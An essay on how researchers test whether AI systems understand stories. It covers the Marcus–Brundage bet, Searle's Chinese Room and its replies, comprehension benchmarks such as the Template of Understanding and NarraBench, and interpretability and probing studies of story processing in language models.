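Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, has also turned the idea into public bets. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his optimism about AI. A machine had to manage three of five tasks, which included early versions of a film task and a novel task.

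The bet now running is with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out the terms on December 30, 2024. Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The first two are about stories:

- **Film:** Watch a new mainstream movie without reading reviews, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters' conflicts and motives and how they change.
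- **Novel:** Read new mainstream novels without reading reviews and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motivation, "going beyond the literal text in ways that would be clear to ordinary people".

The other eight include writing legal briefs without inventing cases, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. Two more involve writing stories, one as Pulitzer-caliber books and the other as Oscar-caliber screenplays.

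A panel of judges chosen by both sides will decide the bet, and may take months. They will consider whether a task is feasible at modest cost. The suggested figures are a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. These rules make narrow training less likely to succeed than on an ordinary benchmark, and requiring new films and novels helps prevent a system from relying on memorized plots.

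The terms leave the judges to decide how many questions a system must get right to answer "reliably". If the standard were 95%, the viewers who scored 82.0% on the old Hollywood films would have failed, although ambiguous questions caused some of their mistakes. The judges could deal with this by having ordinary adults watch the same new film and answer the same questions.

The stakes show how confident Brundage was. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of his. At those odds, the bet is worthwhile on the money alone only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. Both have promised to donate their amounts whatever happens, so the result only decides who picks the charity. On the Metaculus forecasting page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Brundage a 17% chance in early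 2025.

The same page listed a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030. That deadline is later than the bet's, but the contrast suggests that forecasters expected Brundage to lose on other tasks. Even if AI could follow every new film and novel perfectly, he would lose if it failed on Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and one more task. He would win if AI managed every task except the film and novel ones. The judges' decisions on those two tasks will therefore be a better guide to story understanding than the overall result.

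Around the time of the bet, Marcus said in Hoffmann's interview, *Not on the Best Path*, that the film comprehension challenge was still beyond current AI. He said models might get a film partly right some of the time, but "nowhere near as reliably as the average person". He also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. An online review, *2025 in AI predictions*, judged him right but thought AI could perhaps already pass the novel task.

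Marcus had not changed his general view by December 2026. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, he told a technology summit in Dubai that current systems lack reliability and deep comprehension, and that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2027. He and Brundage had agreed that success on eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of the "general" in that term, so Marcus presumably still expects to win. But his remark about deep comprehension is only loosely a prediction about the film and novel tasks. AI has improved a great deal since 2024, and the judges could test the strongest models on a new novel now, before the deadline.

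## What right answers show about understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could answer questions about a story as well as any person and still understand none of it. He was criticizing work on story programs at Yale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Schank had written that one of these programs, SAM, "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge".

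### The hamburger and the Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) uses two short restaurant stories. In one, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the other, a man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip. Neither story mentions eating, but people will say that the second man ate his hamburger and the first did not. Searle accepts that Schank's programs could give the same answers.

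John Searle rejected strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands a story and that its program explains how people understand it. He had no objection to weak AI, his term for using story-understanding programs as tools for studying the mind.

To test that view, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and passing other symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the rules a program. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. They also give him stories in English and questions about them, which he answers in the ordinary way. To the people outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good, but he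 understands the English stories and has no idea that the Chinese ones are about hamburgers.

The encyclopedia summarizes the argument in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives any system running it an understanding of Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle argued that a person could follow the rules of any program without understanding, so no program could be enough by itself to produce understanding. This goes further than pointing out that two systems can reach the same answers in different ways. He also thought the computer had no understanding at all, not even the partial kind he had of German.

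### The systems reply and the robot reply

Some people who heard the argument at Berkeley answered that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, his notes and the stock of symbols. They said the whole system understands Chinese, even if he doesn't.

Searle replied that the man could memorize the whole system and work outdoors. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Even if we say that his head now contains two subsystems, one for each language, only the English one connects the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. The Chinese one just has rules about which squiggle follows which. Searle added that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, because one can also describe digestion as information processing.

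Other philosophers deny that memorizing the rules would turn the man into the system. David Cole suggests asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers won't describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand doesn't prove that no one does.

This exposes a gap in the argument, but it doesn't show that running a program creates understanding. The objection also works best for personal questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in presenting Cole's argument, that Schank's programs could answer only a few third-person questions about what happened in a restaurant. Anyone who had read the story would answer those in much the same way.

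In the robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, the computer is inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. The robot could see and handle hamburgers, and so connect the word with the thing. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined his room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he passes back move the legs, but he doesn't know this. He is still only matching shapes, so in his view the robot understands nothing.

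### Could answers be enough, and are these?

Searle argued that a system could answer every question correctly and still not understand, so a higher score on a story test can't count against his argument.

Researchers can use better tests to make progress on a separate question, which is whether the answers collected so far show that a system can do what a reader does. Someone can reject Searle's argument completely and still believe that SAM didn't understand stories, because it could handle only the few situations its programmers had prepared it for. It is also possible to accept the argument and believe that a current model would answer almost any reasonable question about Nadia and her dog.

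Since a benchmark can ask only a fixed list of questions, its makers need to decide what a reader of the story should know.

### The Template of Understanding

Dunietz and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, complained that test makers usually didn't define comprehension and just looked for questions that were hard for current systems. They compared this to training as a sprinter by copying whatever gym exercises look difficult. Like Paritosh and Marcus, they warned that question writers tend to leave out anything obvious.

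Their alternative, the Template of Understanding, has four groups of questions to ask about the events and characters in any story. They drew on the psychological finding that readers keep track of time, place, causes and goals. For Nadia's story, the questions might include these:

| Part of the template | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Space | Where was Nadia when she called the terrier? |
| Time | Did the dog leave before or after she came home? |
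| Causes | How did the open door lead to the empty bed? |
| Motives | What did Nadia expect to do with the leash? |

Dunietz and colleagues presented the template as a minimum. It leaves out, for example, a story's message and how the story resembles others.

"Why" questions needed a more exact definition, because people accept many kinds of answer. The template treats each one as a contrast. "Why did Rover come inside?" means "Why did Rover come inside rather than stay where he was?" The answer is a chain that covers both possibilities. Rover will get rained on outside but not inside, and he prefers not to be rained on. Each link can need its own explanation, until the chain reaches general knowledge, such as that most dogs dislike rain. The counterfactual test counts too many things as causes, and the contrast helps exclude some of them. Rover could not have come inside if nobody had built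 the house, but the house was there in both cases, so it doesn't explain his choice.

In a trial with 12 stories, five annotators gave similar causes and motives but divided the causal chains into different links. They agreed more about where things were in a scene when they sketched it first.

For an experiment, one annotator wrote out everything the template required for two stories from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese school students. The team turned this into 201 multiple-choice questions in 98 groups. Each group asked for the same information in at least two ways, so that a system couldn't get credit for a fact if it recognized only one wording. They tested XLNet, a pretrained language model from 2019, and two colleagues without technical degrees:

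| Questions | Chance | XLNet | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, counted separately | 15% | 37% | 96% |
| Space and time | 20% | 33% | 93% |
| Causes and motives | 13% | 38% | 97% |
| All, with every wording in the group right | 4% | 20% | 93% |

XLNet scored 81.75% on RACE's own questions and 37% on the new ones. The drop suggests that a system could do well on a school exam without following the basic facts of the stories. But the new questions also had more options (5.1 on average), and the team wrote the distractors to catch systems that match words, so the change of subject doesn't explain the whole drop.

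Dunietz and colleagues also treated XLNet's fall from 37% to 20% as a sign of brittleness, since people's scores fell by only three points. Guessing accounts for most of that difference. With chance at 15%, a system that could answer 26% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 37%. If it could answer those questions in any wording, it would get about 29% of the groups right. XLNet got 20%, so some of its right answers probably depended on the wording, but the evidence is thin because there were only 98 groups from two stories.

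XLNet is far weaker than today's models, so these results don't show how current models would perform. The method is still useful because it produces the obvious questions that people rarely think to ask.

### Fifty tasks and three kinds of question

The template covers only what happens in a story. NarraBench, which Hamilton and colleagues presented at a conference in March 2026, also covers how someone tells it, and why. Its fifty tasks fall under four headings:

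- **Story:** characters, events, plot and setting, such as who knows whom or what caused an event.
- **Narration:** point of view and style, such as whose eyes the reader sees through.
- **Discourse:** the order and timing of the telling, such as whether the writer is holding back important information.
- **Situatedness:** the real-world context, such as the genre or the author's intent.

Hamilton and colleagues found openly available data for only half of the 78 benchmarks they surveyed. They compared those 39 with their list of tasks on three points: how much of the text a question covers, what form the answer takes, and how many answers are acceptable. Ten benchmarks matched a task on all three points and 14 matched on two. They estimated that existing benchmarks cover about 27% of the tasks well. Nineteen benchmarks tested story content, only two tested narration, and none tested style.

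The 27% is partly due to how Hamilton and colleagues defined a benchmark: they required open data and software for running it on any model. COPA, GLUCOSE and Cosmos QA are not among the matches, and the survey lists no benchmark for causality. The figure therefore greatly understates how much researchers have studied causes in stories. It also weights every task equally, so identifying the platform where a story appeared counts as much as explaining a character's motives. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested which tasks matter most.

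Their other distinction is probably more useful to test makers. They sort the tasks by how far good readers can differ:

| Acceptable answers | Tasks | Example from Nadia's story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One (deterministic) | 20 | Who called the terrier? |
| One that most readers give (consensus) | 11 | Who is the main character? |
| Several, depending on the reader (perspectival) | 19 | Why did the boy share his sandwich? |

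By this count, 30 of the 50 tasks don't have a single correct answer. Yet all but two of the examined benchmarks score answers as if each task had one.

Suppose ten readers explain why the boy shared his sandwich. Six say he thought the dog was hungry, three say he wanted company, and one says he hoped to keep the dog. If only the most common answer counts, a model gets no credit for answering that he wanted company, although three of the ten readers gave the same answer.

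Giving credit in proportion to the number of readers helps, but not completely. A model that always gave the majority answer would average 0.6 points. A model that varied its answers exactly as the readers do would average only 0.46:

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

To reward a model for recognizing the range of good answers, researchers would have to compare the range of its answers with the range of readers' answers, or ask it to list a character's plausible motives and support each from the text.

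Many test makers keep only the items on which their checkers agree, as on the Story Cloze Test. This gives a fair answer key, but it removes the questions that a reading group might most want to discuss.

In *LitVISTA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), annotators read chapters of literary works and labeled events by whether each moves the plot forward, adds detail or pauses the action. Their consistency was only 0.49 on these labels, compared with 0.76 on the links between events. Lu and colleagues explained that an event's role can have several plausible readings. They kept the disputed material, and two further annotators resolved the disagreements into one answer key.

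GPT-5.2-pro's labels had an F1 score of 0.45 against that key. Some of its apparent mistakes may have been readings that an original annotator would have defended. Scoring each annotator against the final key in the same way would show how much of the shortfall this explains.

### Disabling a model's response to stories

Researchers can also look for evidence inside a model. Liu and colleagues, whose Story Cloze scores for Gemma and Llama come from the same study, investigated whether parts of language models respond to how story-like a text is, and what happens without those parts. Their main method had four steps:

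1. Language models rated 13,530 short passages from 18 genres, including fables, memoirs and legal texts. The ratings covered the presence of a central character, the order of events, and how easily a reader could imagine the scene.
2. The team ran the passages through each model and recorded its internal activity. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break this activity down into many thousands of simpler patterns, called features.
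3. They selected the features whose activity rose with the ratings (a correlation of at least 0.5). There were 2,529 in Gemma-2-2B and 1,211 in Llama-3.1-8B, less than 1% of the total in each case.
4. They disabled these features by subtracting their contribution as the model processed a text. For comparison, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen features, using ten random sets.

Across 394 other passages, disabling the selected features hurt the models' next-word prediction more on those that people had rated as more story-like. The correlation was 0.86 for Gemma and 0.84 for Llama, compared with less than 0.1 when random features were disabled.

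Disabling story features also changed what the models wrote. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about somebody who swerves to avoid a car and falls off. When the features most closely tied to characters were disabled, it wrote instructions for fixing a bicycle. In a blind comparison of 90 pairs of Llama's texts, three of the researchers judged the version with all the story features disabled to be less story-like 78 times.

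The team then tried the models on two story tests, and on OpenBookQA, which has elementary science questions, as a control. The last two columns show the change in percentage points:

| Test | Model | Normal score | Story features disabled | Random features disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XStoryCloze (English) | Gemma | 82.7% | −11.6 | −2.6 |
| XStoryCloze (English) | Llama | 85.0% | −7.1 | −0.7 |
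| Cosmos QA | Gemma | 42.6% | −6.2 | −3.4 |
| Cosmos QA | Llama | 81.2% | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma | 69.4% | −0.5 | −3.1 |
| OpenBookQA | Llama | 86.9% | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Disabling the story features made the models clearly worse at choosing story endings on XStoryCloze and had little effect on the science questions. The extra loss on Cosmos QA was much smaller, at 2.8 points for Gemma and 1.6 for Llama. Even on XStoryCloze, Gemma kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing and Llama kept about four-fifths, so most of that advantage did not depend on these features.

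Gemma also did worse in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, but Llama's losses in those languages were no larger than random features could explain. Three tests of whether models prefer false or unsupported statements showed no consistent effect.

The test format may explain why scores fell most on XStoryCloze. There, the model compares the probabilities of story endings, so anything that makes it worse at predicting story-like sentences can directly lower its score. On the other two tests, it only has to predict the letter of an option.

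It is also unclear what the features represent. Some automatic descriptions fit well, such as one about chronological events. Others mention punctuation and the ends of sentences, which could differ between fiction and legal texts for reasons unrelated to plot. The random features also did not match the selected ones in strength or in position within the model, so a fair comparison would need better-matched sets.

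Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that it is circular to assume story tests measure how a model makes sense of events, and then use those tests to conclude that its story features help it do so. The models they studied were also small. The largest has 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so stronger models may work differently.

A feature can respond to story-like text without tracking what happens in the story. For example, "Karen hated her roommate" is about as story-like as "Karen became good friends with her roommate."

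### The vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger

De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, came closer to testing whether a model tracks the content of a story. They used 25 pairs of almost identical stories, 18 of them from psychological research on reading. Each pair shares a sentence that fits one story but is inconsistent with an earlier passage in the other, as when Mary orders a cheeseburger after being described as a strict vegetarian.

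The first measure was perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. For all six models tested, which had between 7 and 72 billion parameters, the key sentence had higher perplexity in the inconsistent version.

The team then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes as it processes a text. From the state at the end of the key sentence, the probes identified the inconsistent version with 80% to 96% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The key sentence was the same in both versions, so the probes must have used information the model had carried over from earlier in the story. By the end of the story, their accuracy had fallen to between 60% and 82%.

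The models' own judgments were much less accurate. When asked to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, Qwen2.5-7B gave the consistent versions an average of 6.63 and the inconsistent ones 6.61. Llama-3.1-70B did best, with 6.47 and 4.61. For four of the six models the difference was less than a point. Two of the models could reason before answering, but this didn't reliably help. The reasoning from one of them included the question of whether it was odd for a character to exercise before and after his walks.

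De Langis and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected surprise rather than incoherence, so the results don't establish that the models represented the contradiction internally but didn't mention it. Mary winning the lottery would also have been unexpected, but it wouldn't contradict anything. A third version of each story, with a surprising but consistent event, would help separate surprise from incoherence.

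The probes also had an easier task. The researchers trained them on labeled examples and applied them at the exact sentence where the problem occurred, while the models had to find it themselves. A rating of 6 also isn't plainly wrong for a story with one odd sentence, and the study has no human ratings on the same scale for comparison.

De Langis and colleagues also reported that models reacted more strongly when an event clashed with its setting, such as wearing old jeans to a formal restaurant, than when a character acted out of character. They suggested that models rely more on general knowledge than on what a story establishes about a person. On the original stories, Llama-3.1-70B's perplexity rose from 16 to 31 for clashes with the setting and from 6 to 12 for clashes with a character. The first increase is larger in absolute terms, but both are roughly a doubling. The proportional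 increase was larger for characters in two of the other models. The probes generally worked better on settings, so the idea may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the raw perplexity figures.

### What a look inside adds

Evidence from inside a model can help explain a score. The small Qwen model that reached 94% on FlawedFictions may have found the contradictions or just recognized edited prose. If its answers depended on a part of the model that links a later sentence to the fact it contradicts, that would support the view that it found the contradictions. Such evidence can also reveal information that a model has but doesn't use in its answers, as may have happened with Mary.

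A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's answers. Disabling a component shows that it affects the answers, but not what it represents. A stronger experiment would combine the two methods by finding the pattern that marks a contradiction, removing it, and checking whether the model stops reporting contradictions but still reports other surprises.

Evidence from a model's internals can't replace behavioral tests, because researchers need those tests to learn what a component does. If the endings on XStoryCloze contain clues, a drop in the score after disabling some features could mean that the model can no longer use them. It is often easier to change the story and see whether the answer changes, and anyone can do that with a commercial model whose internals are private.

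None of this evidence, including the few thousand features in Llama, would have persuaded Searle, because he did not accept even an exact simulation of a brain's activity as proof of understanding. In 1980 he answered the objection that a program could simulate every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man operating a set of water pipes in which each connection stands for a synapse in that brain. The man turns the right valves and the right Chinese answers come out, but neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle thought such a simulation copies only the "formal shadow" of what the brain does and leaves out its power to produce understanding.

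Searle thought that learning how a machine worked could only weaken the case that it had a mind. He agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be reasonable to assume it had a mind, as long as nobody knew how it worked. But once people learned that a formal program produced the behavior, he thought they should drop the assumption.

For anyone who accepts the systems reply, a system's inner workings matter a great deal. A system that looks up stored answers could give the same answers to a short list of questions as one that tracks where each character is and what they believe. Only the second would be a good candidate for understanding the story, and it should also do better on questions nobody had prepared it for.
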